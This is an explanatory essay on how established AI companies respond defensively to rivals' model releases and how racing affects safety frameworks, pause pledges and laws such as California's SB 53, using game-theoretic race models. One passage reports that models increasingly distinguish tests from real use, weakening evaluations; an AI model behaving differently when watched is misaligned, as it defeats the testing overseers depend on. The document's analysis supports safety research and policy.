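# How established firms respond to rivals' AI, and what this does to safety norms

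## What counts as an incumbent, a defensive response and a safety norm

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete for users, staff and investors. They also publish safety promises, such as testing a model before releasing it or holding it back if it proves too dangerous. When one company releases a strong new model, its established rivals tend to rush out their own, lobby over the rules, or buy up talent and technology. People who follow the industry disagree about how these moves affect the safety promises, and their dispute is hard to understand unless "incumbent", "defensive response" and "safety norm" have fixed meanings.

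Most of the companies discussed here are frontier developers, companies that train some of the world's most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind develops Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which makes Grok.

### Incumbents and challengers

An incumbent is a firm with an established market position that a rival's AI threatens, and the challenger is that rival. In late 2022 Google was the incumbent, because OpenAI's new ChatGPT threatened its search engine. By December 2025 OpenAI was defending its own position against Google's Gemini 3, as Goldman reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025).

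Whether a company is an incumbent or a challenger depends on the market and the time. In 2025, Google was still an incumbent in search but a challenger in chatbots, even though it was older and richer than OpenAI. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, while Google's Gemini had 650 million monthly users.

An incumbent's own products can also threaten its business. Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times in December 2022 that Google earns its money from advertising links beside search results, and that a chatbot that answers in a few sentences gives people less reason to click on them. A good Google chatbot could therefore hurt Google's own advertising business. An incumbent in that position may hold back a technology until a rival forces it to act.

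### Defensive responses

A defensive response is an action an incumbent takes because a rival's AI threatens it, and would not otherwise have taken at that time.

Faster release is the most visible kind of defensive response. The incumbent launches a product earlier than planned, or moves staff and computing power from other projects to the threatened product.

A firm may lobby for looser rules so that it can move faster, or for stricter ones that burden its rivals more than itself. But firms lobby against costly rules whether or not a competitor has just released something. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that California's legislators weakened SB 53, the state's AI safety law, after lobbying by the tech industry. That lobbying alone is not evidence that any firm was responding to a rival's model.

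Instead of merging with a start-up, a large firm can hire its leading staff and license its technology, in what is called a hiring-and-licensing deal. As with mergers, the date helps show whether such a deal was a response to a rival. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for roughly $500 million, almost nine years before ChatGPT appeared, so the purchase cannot have been a response to ChatGPT. Meta's recruitment in 2025 is more likely to have been a defensive response. Goldman notes that dozens of OpenAI researchers had left for places including Meta's new Superintelligence Labs, led by the former head of the start-up Scale AI.

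It is hard to tell a defensive move from one already planned, even when the timing suggests a reaction. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal emergency over Gemini 3. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, quotes the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo saying that the model had been "in the works for a while" and that the emergency had helped but was not the reason for the release date. Her colleagues added that customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI had finished it before the emergency began. OpenAI has an interest in looking unhurried, but an outsider could check the claim about testing. If that claim is true, the model was already planned, and the defensive response was to move staff and computing power to ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising.

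Google's case is similar. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later. On that account, Google would have launched the product anyway, and only the date was defensive. It is therefore more useful to ask what changed after the rival's release (the date, the staffing, the time allowed for testing) than whether the whole product was a reaction.

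### What safety norms consist of

A safety norm is a safety practice that firms in the industry follow and expect one another to follow, whether or not a law requires it. In AI the main ones are tests before release, published model reports, safety frameworks, outside review and promises to pause.

The tests come in two broad kinds. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave, for example by coaxing it into giving instructions for making a weapon. Capability evaluations measure how much a model could help someone who wants to do harm. A careless evaluation makes a model look weaker than it is, so testers have to draw out its full abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a commitment to do so in seven of the twelve company policies it examined.

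Companies publish a model report, often called a system card or model card, when they release a model. It describes the tests, their results and the model's known limits. Without it, outsiders have little way of knowing whether the testing took place.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the company must apply stronger mitigations, which are measures that reduce a model's risk, such as blocking dangerous requests or securing the model against theft. In the version of Anthropic's framework that METR examined, a model crossed one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *International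 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

How risky a model appears under a safety framework depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI's framework measured the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's measured it against a world without generative AI. The risk a model adds to such a baseline is its marginal risk. If a company includes competitors' models in the baseline, every dangerous model a competitor releases makes the company's own look safer. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards could weaken collectively as a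 result.

Outside review ranges from letting independent experts test a model before release to having auditors check whether the company followed its own framework. There is little of it so far. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI found independent oversight largely absent from the twelve frameworks they scored.

A promise to pause is the most expensive to keep, because the company may lose customers to its rivals. METR found that nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a model's release and eight set conditions for halting development. A promise to pause is a unilateral commitment if it binds the company whatever its competitors do, and a competitor-contingent commitment if it depends on what they do.

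### From voluntary promises to law

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of voluntary commitments at the White House. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, preserves the fact sheet under the title *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

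In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which at the time meant GPT-4, Claude 2 and their contemporaries. The wording leaves open whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the date of each later release. If it refers to the date of release, an incumbent hurrying to catch up with a rival has not promised to red-team a model that only matches the rival's.

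The commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Sixteen organisations signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), and four more joined later. They agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Some signatories did not follow through. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, and two of the original signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no full framework in the summer of 2026, when the Future of Life Institute graded them for its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

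California then made part of this practice a legal duty. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its heaviest duties fall on developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenues above $500 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). In the statute, the legislature found that major developers already published frameworks as good practice, but that not all of them did so consistently enough to protect the public (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Singer, Bateman and colleagues, in *Trust but Verify* (2026), describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims, and note that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

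| Practice | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | California, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Internal and external red-teaming | Risk assessment before release and, as appropriate, during training | Company describes its own tests and summarises the results |
| Model report | Yes, for major new models | Yes | Yes, at or before release |
| Safety framework | No | Yes | Yes, and the company must comply with it |
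| Outside review | Independent experts take part in red-teaming | Company considers outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Company discloses how far outsiders took part |
| Promise to pause | No | Yes, in the extreme case | None required |

California law does not require large developers to promise a pause, but a developer that includes such a promise in its framework must comply with it. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues report that fines can reach $1 million per violation, but that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. Such a law makes breaking a promise riskier, and it may also give cautious legal departments a reason to promise less.

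The European Union's AI Act gives companies less discretion. Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most advanced models have had to assess and mitigate large-scale risks, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. It can demand access to a model, require mitigations, order a model off the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Most of the relevant companies try to show compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties, as ITPro reported in *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*, but it is still subject to the Act.

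### When a norm is weaker or stronger

A safety norm is weaker if the promise covers less, firms do less in practice, or fewer firms follow it.

The promise is the easiest part to measure because successive versions of a framework can be compared. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Changing "must" to "may", for example, counts as a weakening. Zhu found that 75 percent of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and that companies' own accounts of their revisions omitted weakenings more often than strengthenings. The 75 percent figure needs some care because commitments that moved in both directions counted as weakened, which raises the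 share, and because an AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding. Anthropic is one of the companies studied, and Zhu then reviewed part of the coding. The figure also gives only the direction of change and does not show that a rival's model was the cause.

Practice is much harder to see from outside. Stelling and colleagues, who scored the twelve frameworks between 8 and 34 percent, caution that what a company writes down may not match what it does. Practice can also weaken without any firm cutting it back. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so the same test now gives less assurance. Counting the firms that adopt a norm is simpler, as with the Seoul frameworks or Meta's refusal in Europe, but a signature shows only that a firm has made a promise.

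These measures can change in opposite directions, even within a single document. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published safety frameworks that covered more risks in more detail than before, while weakening or voiding their pledges to pause unilaterally. Judging the norm by the length of the frameworks would therefore give the opposite result from judging it by the pledge to pause, so a claim that safety norms have become stronger or weaker has to specify which part of the norm has changed.

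There are three main positions on how defensive responses affect these norms. The first is that defensive responses erode the norms, because a firm that fears losing its market cuts testing short and drops promises its rivals have not made. The second is that they strengthen the norms, because established firms have reputations to protect and the means to spread good practice through the industry and into law. The third is that the norms mainly serve the incumbents' market position by raising rivals' costs.

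## The case that defensive responses erode safety norms

People who think competition erodes safety usually write about "race dynamics" and seldom about incumbents and challengers. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, write that race dynamics "create pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing". Bengio and colleagues, whose advisers include nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, argue that competition worsens the trade-off between speed and safety, because a company that delays a release to run more tests risks losing market share to less cautious rivals.

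Some heads of AI companies say much the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both men have an interest in blaming their speed on their rivals, but their account is also what the theory would predict.

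On this argument, safety norms can erode even if everyone at these companies cares about safety as much as before. After a rival's release, an incumbent loses more by waiting. Once several firms are in this position, each can gain a little by being slightly less careful than the others.

### Why a threatened firm stops waiting

An established firm gains little from a new product that takes customers away from its old one. Kenneth Arrow made this point in 1962, and Jean Tirole later named it the replacement effect, according to Shapiro (2012) in *Competition and Innovation*. If a monopolist earns 100 a year and a new product would raise that to 120, the monopolist gains 20 a year. A newcomer that took over the same market would gain 120. In *Coopting Disruption*, Lemley and Wansley (2024) consider this the most important reason large incumbents fail to innovate. They add that managers prefer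 small improvements that please existing customers.

A rival's release changes the incumbent's calculation, because the incumbent may now lose customers whatever it does. Suppose an incumbent has a chatbot ready and expects safety failures to cost it an illustrative 30 if it releases the chatbot as it is.

| | No rival yet | Rival has released |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if the incumbent holds back | 100 | 40 |
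| Profit if it releases | 120 | 80 |
| Gain from release | 20 | 40 |
| Expected cost of a safety failure | 30 | 30 |
| Net result of releasing | −10 | +10 |

The incumbent holds back in the first case and releases in the second, even though the chatbot is as dangerous as before and the firm's managers may be just as worried about it. It releases because it now expects to earn 50 if it does and only 40 if it holds back, though both are less than the 100 it used to earn.

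The rival changes the firm's decision only for products whose expected safety cost is between 20 and 40. With or without the rival, the firm would release a product with a lower expected cost and hold back one with a higher cost. The expected cost of 30 includes only the firm's own losses, such as lawsuits and lost customers. Harm to other people affects the decision only if the firm has to pay for it or chooses to count it.

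Google was in a similar situation in late 2022, with search advertising to protect and a capable conversational model, LaMDA, that it had kept private. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* noted that once ChatGPT was public, waiting for the perfect business model could mean losing the market. TheWrap also expected ChatGPT to absorb criticism as more people used it. If so, a rival's release can both increase what a firm gains by releasing its own model and reduce the damage it expects from a failure, because the public has already seen another company's chatbot make mistakes.

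So far the example explains why the incumbent releases earlier, but not why it tests less. Suppose that tests and repairs would cut the expected cost of failure from 30 to 10 but delay the release. Before the rival appears, the delay costs the incumbent, say, 5, so it tests the chatbot before releasing it, for a net gain of 5 (20 − 5 − 10). After the rival appears, customers leave every week and the same delay costs 25. Testing first is still worth 5 (40 − 25 − 10), but releasing at once is now worth 10 (40 − 30), so the firm skips the tests. The tests cut the expected cost of failure by 20, so the firm runs them only if the delay costs less than that.

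This reasoning has limits because Arrow compared a competitive firm with a monopolist that faced no risk of a rival innovating first, and he considered inventions that make an existing product cheaper. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that Arrow's ranking can reverse when the invention is a new product. In its model, if the new product is better than the old one, a monopolist that would sell both has more reason to innovate than a firm that would sell only the new one in competition with the old. An incumbent with a clearly superior chatbot might therefore have released it even without a threat from a rival.

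It is also doubtful that the restraint that disappears was ever a safety norm. In the first case of the table, the firm held back partly because the chatbot would have earned little. An outsider who saw only that the product was unreleased might have thought the firm more cautious than it was. A norm erodes in the stricter sense when a firm drops something it did for safety, like the tests in the second half of the example.

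### How rivalry sets the level of safety

The example treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but in a real market the rival also decides how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that situation as a race between teams to build the first transformative AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. This risk depends only on the winner's precautions, because no other team's AI gets built.

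A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Enmity between companies need not involve hostility. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) connects it with the first-mover advantage: if coming second still pays well, *e* is low. The paper also points out that a payoff of zero for everyone assumes that a disaster hits all firms equally. This assumption suits a global catastrophe better than a faulty chatbot, which mostly harms its maker and users.

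The maximum μ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. At μ = 1, a team can make up the full gap between the least and most capable teams by dropping all precautions. At a higher μ, skimping on safety makes up less of that gap.

Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 know nothing about either team's capability, including their own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.50. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut. If both do, each again wins half the time, but there is a 10 percent chance of disaster, and each team's expected payoff falls to 0.45.

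Neither team has gained anything, and both still have a reason to cut safety further until they reach *s* = 0.5. If one team then went down to 0.4, its chance of winning would again rise to 59.5 percent, but its AI would be less likely to work, so its payoff would fall from 0.25 to about 0.24. Both teams choosing 0.5 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, since neither can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had stayed safe.

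In general, a team that lowers *s* by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it also makes its AI slightly more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. More teams or greater enmity lower the safety level, and a higher μ raises it.

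Safety also depends on what the teams know about each other. If each knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk by choosing lower safety levels. With two teams and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, up to a maximum of 1.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team could then overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 0.3, and would prefer a 0.3 chance of success to certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where the second team could overtake it only by giving up all precautions. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1.

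The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. The order of the other two columns varies. At low enmity, teams can be safer when they know everything than when each knows only its own capability. Adding teams can also reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal (μ = 10, with *e* = 1), the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. It falls because only weak teams take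 risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The case in which everyone knows everyone's capability comes closest to a defensive response. The incumbent learns from a challenger's strong release that its lead is smaller than it thought. If the lead shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2 and *e* = 1, the incumbent's safety level also falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The model therefore predicts that leaders cut safety most when they discover that someone is close behind, and don't cut it when they are far enough ahead.

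The percentages mean little, since nobody knows what μ or *e* would be for real companies. The model is useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect, and that careful people can end up in a dangerous race none of them wanted. Researchers have since turned such races into games for human players and, as in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), for language models.

### When rivals can hold each other back

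The teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other. But AI companies release one system after another and watch each other closely, so a company can slow down, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if the rival does not. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race of this kind in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a constant rate *g* that is slower than full speed. No disaster can occur as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the threshold. If the leading firm exceeds it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk stays the same or grows as the firm gets further ahead. A firm's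 profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

The firms can either race, developing at full speed forever, or pace. When they pace, a leader close enough to the threshold waits for safety and its rival to catch up, and then both firms advance together as fast as the threshold moves. Which of these can last depends on the "effective hazard", a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the threshold onwards.

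If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), permanent pacing cannot be sustained and the firms race. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, a firm would slow down for a while even against a rival that never does, so pacing is an equilibrium and endless racing is not. Between these values, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

In one of their illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If two equally advanced firms pace together from the threshold, each earns 0.400 per unit of its initial profit rate. If both race, each earns 0.345, so both would prefer to pace. But a firm that is slightly ahead earns only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. It does better to race too, even though it would willingly slow down if its rival did the same. This is very close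 to what Hassabis and Amodei said about themselves.

When the risk is low, however, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, so an agreement between them would not help, and their profits do not reflect the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms took any of that harm into account. They also find that faster progress in safety and greater patience favour pacing. But racing remains possible when the risk is low enough, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

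Secrecy makes restraint harder. Companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they have released. If a rival sees a model only after a delay *L*, a firm that secretly goes to full speed while the rival keeps pace with the threshold can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the rival notices. When the threshold moves at half of full speed (*g* = 1/2) and the delay is a year, the lead is half a year of full-speed development, and if both race from then on, the rival never closes it. At intermediate risk, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is below a certain limit. Outside evaluators who track companies' internal models could shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example.

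This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing about rivals usually made things worse. The difference is whether firms can respond to each other's moves. In a race with a single decision, a team that learns its rival is close can only use that information to cut its own precautions. In a continuing race, a firm with the same information can slow down without being cheated, because it would soon see a rival speeding up and could respond.

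At intermediate risk, the threat of a defensive response protects the safe outcome, which complicates the case against such responses. Each firm holds back because it expects that speeding up would lead its rival to race too. But if a challenger speeds up anyway and the incumbent follows, both are in a race, and in the strategies that Fudenberg and Koh use for this case, the race never ends.

Trust and the speed of information both affect whether firms ever stop racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that cannot restart once they stop, and each suspects the other of being a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster, even when neither is that type. Both can also race until disaster without any suspicion if each would learn only slowly that the other had stopped. Speeding up detection eventually helps, but at intermediate levels of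 trust the first improvements can do harm, because a firm that expects to find out quickly may prefer to let the other stop first.

In that model, even a monopolist would develop its AI until the extra profit no longer justified the extra risk. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when two firms can see each other stop, they go at least that far. Only the risk beyond what a monopolist would take can therefore count as erosion caused by rivalry.

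### What the argument takes for granted

The incumbent in the numerical example skipped its tests because a delay would have lost it 25 and the tests would have saved it only 20. That result depends on tests taking time, late arrivals losing customers, and an untested chatbot selling as well as a tested one.

The assumption that safety work slows releases is plausible for long evaluations by outside experts, but much less so for tests that run overnight. If the delay from testing lost the incumbent only 5, testing first would be worth 25 to it and releasing at once only 10. Likewise, in the race model, when μ rises from 1 to 2 and skimping on safety gains less, the chance of disaster for two teams that know neither their own capabilities nor each other's drops from 50 percent to zero. Some safety work may even improve the product, since businesses want models that follow instructions reliably,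 and a hurried firm has no reason to cut that work. Competition should therefore erode slow practices first, such as outside review and pauses, and leave quick automated tests largely intact.

Even if companies in a race keep up their safety work and honor their promises about testing, they can still add to the risk by moving fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) simulates three laboratories in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the simulation, requiring every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, instead of 5 percent, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. A common rule on how much computing power goes into making models more capable lowers it to about 4 percent.

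The argument does not require the winner to take the whole prize, but it weakens as the runner-up's share grows. Halving *e* in the race model lowers the chance of disaster in every column of the table. In the continuing race, the range of risk in which firms may race although both would prefer to pace is (1 − *g*)β wide. This range shrinks towards zero as β falls, that is, as a rival's progress does less damage to a firm's own profit.

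Gan uses a simulation to estimate how much of the added risk of catastrophe from racing is due to the contest for the prize. The simulated laboratories get through the period in 18 months when they race and in 69 months under the common rule. The chance of catastrophe is higher when they race because they compete for the prize and because each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The contest's share falls to 65 percent when averaged over the order in which the two causes are removed. These figures assume a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25 percent, they fall to 69 and 44 percent.

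These results depend heavily on their inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The simulation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for laboratories to race that fast, not how strong it actually is. In the model, the contest disappears if every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, since nobody can then get ahead, but real companies publish late and keep some research private.

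Coming second in the chatbot market has been less damaging than the models assume. Google released its chatbot after OpenAI did, yet by late 2025 OpenAI was the one defending its position. An incumbent with Google's money and distribution may be able to delay a release for a few months of testing when a start-up could not. But a firm's managers may not know this at the time, and they act on the harm they fear a delay will do.

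The remaining assumption is that buyers cannot see how safe a product is. If they could, a careless release would lose customers. Suppose skipping the tests were visible and cost the incumbent 10 in sales. The untested release would then be worth nothing (30 − 30), while testing first would still be worth 5, so the firm would test. Neither the race between teams nor the race towards a rising threshold includes buyers who reward caution. That omission is realistic for most consumers, who cannot judge whether a company's tests for dangerous abilities drew out everything the model can do.

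*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models business customers that negotiate fees with AI providers. The threat of a new competitor, or of an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, gives these customers a better alternative, so they pay less. The providers' investment in safety stays the same, because this changes only how the two sides divide the gains. Competition does not erode safety in such a market, at least as long as the lower fees still cover the cost of safety work. The model covers how much a provider invests, but not whether it releases a product months too early because a rival has just released one.

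## The case that defensive responses strengthen safety norms

Like AI companies, drug companies gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not usually compete by cutting safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and they doubted that AI companies had equally strong incentives. But if a careless release would cost an AI company a lot, the company has a reason to be careful even when it is hurrying to answer a rival. It may also copy its rivals' precautions, or press for rules that make rivals match its own.

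### What an established firm could lose

A start-up that causes a disaster cannot pay out more than it is worth. Askell and colleagues note that this limit may lead companies to give too little weight to catastrophic failures. An established firm has more customers to lose, a better-known name and more money for a court to take, so it might bring more caution to a market than the challenger that opened it.

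Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and removes a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of harm. A firm worth $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion, so the precaution saves the firm only $50 million on average, and the firm skips it. A firm worth $1 trillion could have to pay for all the harm, so the precaution saves that firm $500 million on average, and the firm takes it.

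Firms can also benefit from entering late, because they can learn from the front-runner's research and often know more about the market and the rules they will face. If these advantages are large enough, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge they may be, firms have less reason to hurry.

However, this kind of caution can make a company's model less useful. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company and a newcomer, and assumes that the public and regulators hold the established company to a stricter safety limit. Each company divides its training data between making its model useful and making it safe. Because these goals partly conflict, the stricter limit leaves the established company with a less useful model than it could have built.

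A newcomer that faces weaker limits can overtake an established company with much less data. At settings based on real language models, once the established company's dataset is large, doubling it raises the amount the newcomer needs by only about 68 percent. Beyond a certain size, more data gives the established company no further protection. So the firm with the most to lose from an accident may also be the easiest to overtake, at least while its rivals face weaker limits.

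An established firm that responds defensively is often new to the market it is entering. Google's chatbot had no users yet in 2022, so a failure would have hurt Google mainly by damaging its reputation, while waiting put its search business at risk. A firm's existing assets can make it cautious about accidents, but they can also lead it to take risks with a new product in order to protect them.

Experimental evidence also counts against the idea that latecomers are careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants could choose unsafe development, which was faster. Those who were behind chose it more often, and participants also reacted to what their opponent had just done. They had no established business to protect, though, so the experiment tests the temptation to catch up but not the concern for reputation that might restrain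 a real firm.

The reputation argument works best for failures that the public would blame on the whole company and that the company could pay for. If an accident did $10 trillion of harm, even the trillion-dollar firm in the example would bear only a tenth of it.

### Customers who pay for safety

A company known for safety may also earn a "trust premium" in the form of customers, partnerships and talented staff, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). It may be better prepared for future regulation and have more influence over it. This can strengthen safety norms only if buyers can recognise a safer product and are willing to pay for it.

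In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the model in which a new competitor lowered AI providers' fees but not their safety spending, business buyers have a direct reason to care about safety. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

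The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, which makes the chatbot safer for every agency. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides whether to add safety training that helps only itself, and competes for travellers. Accidents cost the provider nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

Competition pulls an agency's safety spending in opposite directions. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win travellers from its rivals, which is a reason to spend more. But competition also leaves each agency with less business, so a saving on each booking adds up to less. The balance depends on how similar the agencies' services are. For two agencies, the paper's formulas give the following gains from a small cut in one agency's costs, with the gain for unrelated services set at 100:

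| Similarity of the two services | Gain to the agency that cuts its costs | Gain to both agencies together |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 100 | 100 |
| Two-thirds of the way to identical | 84 | 56 |
| Almost identical | 89 | 44 |

As the services become more alike, an agency's reason to spend on safety first weakens and then recovers a little. This is one sense in which the effect of competition does not always go in the same direction.

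The agency gains more than the two agencies combined because some of its gain comes at its rival's expense. So the paper finds that competition generally leads such firms to invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise the industry's total profit. But agencies that do not compete at all have the strongest reason to invest, as the first row of the table shows.

When there are more agencies, each has less business and spends less on its own safety training, but the provider spends more because one improvement to its model earns higher fees from more customers. Adding an agency reduces the total safety training behind each chatbot when there are few agencies, but increases it when there are many, because the provider's spending then dominates. At that point, the agencies may stop doing any training of their own.

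Even then, the provider may spend too little on safety, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit. The agencies together would pay more for a safer model, but each negotiates its own fee separately.

All this competition is among the AI provider's customers, so it gives the provider a reason to make its model safe, but not to make it safer in response to a rival's release. The analysis also leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only errors that more training data can reduce, such as toxic language or unqualified advice.

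Many people whom AI could harm are not customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Bias in the software harms the defendant, but the buyer is a court system. Similarly, a travel agency has little reason to pay for tests of whether its chatbot could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Competition for customers should therefore do more to make AI reliable and polite than to encourage the tests of dangerous capabilities that are central to most safety frameworks.

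### Copying a rival's safety practice

A company that adopts a precaution and stays competitive shows its rivals that they could do the same. Customers, staff and governments may then ask why the rivals have not adopted the precaution. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and hoped to start one with its September 2023 framework.

In its own review of the results, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In May 2025 Anthropic began using stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including programs called classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It says the cost was reasonable and that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in taking credit for this, but the dates broadly fit its account, since OpenAI's first framework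 appeared in 2023 and Google DeepMind's in 2024.

By October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with a framework (the twelve companies that METR lists, plus Shanghai AI Lab). Judged only by the number of organisations with frameworks, the race to the top looks like a success.

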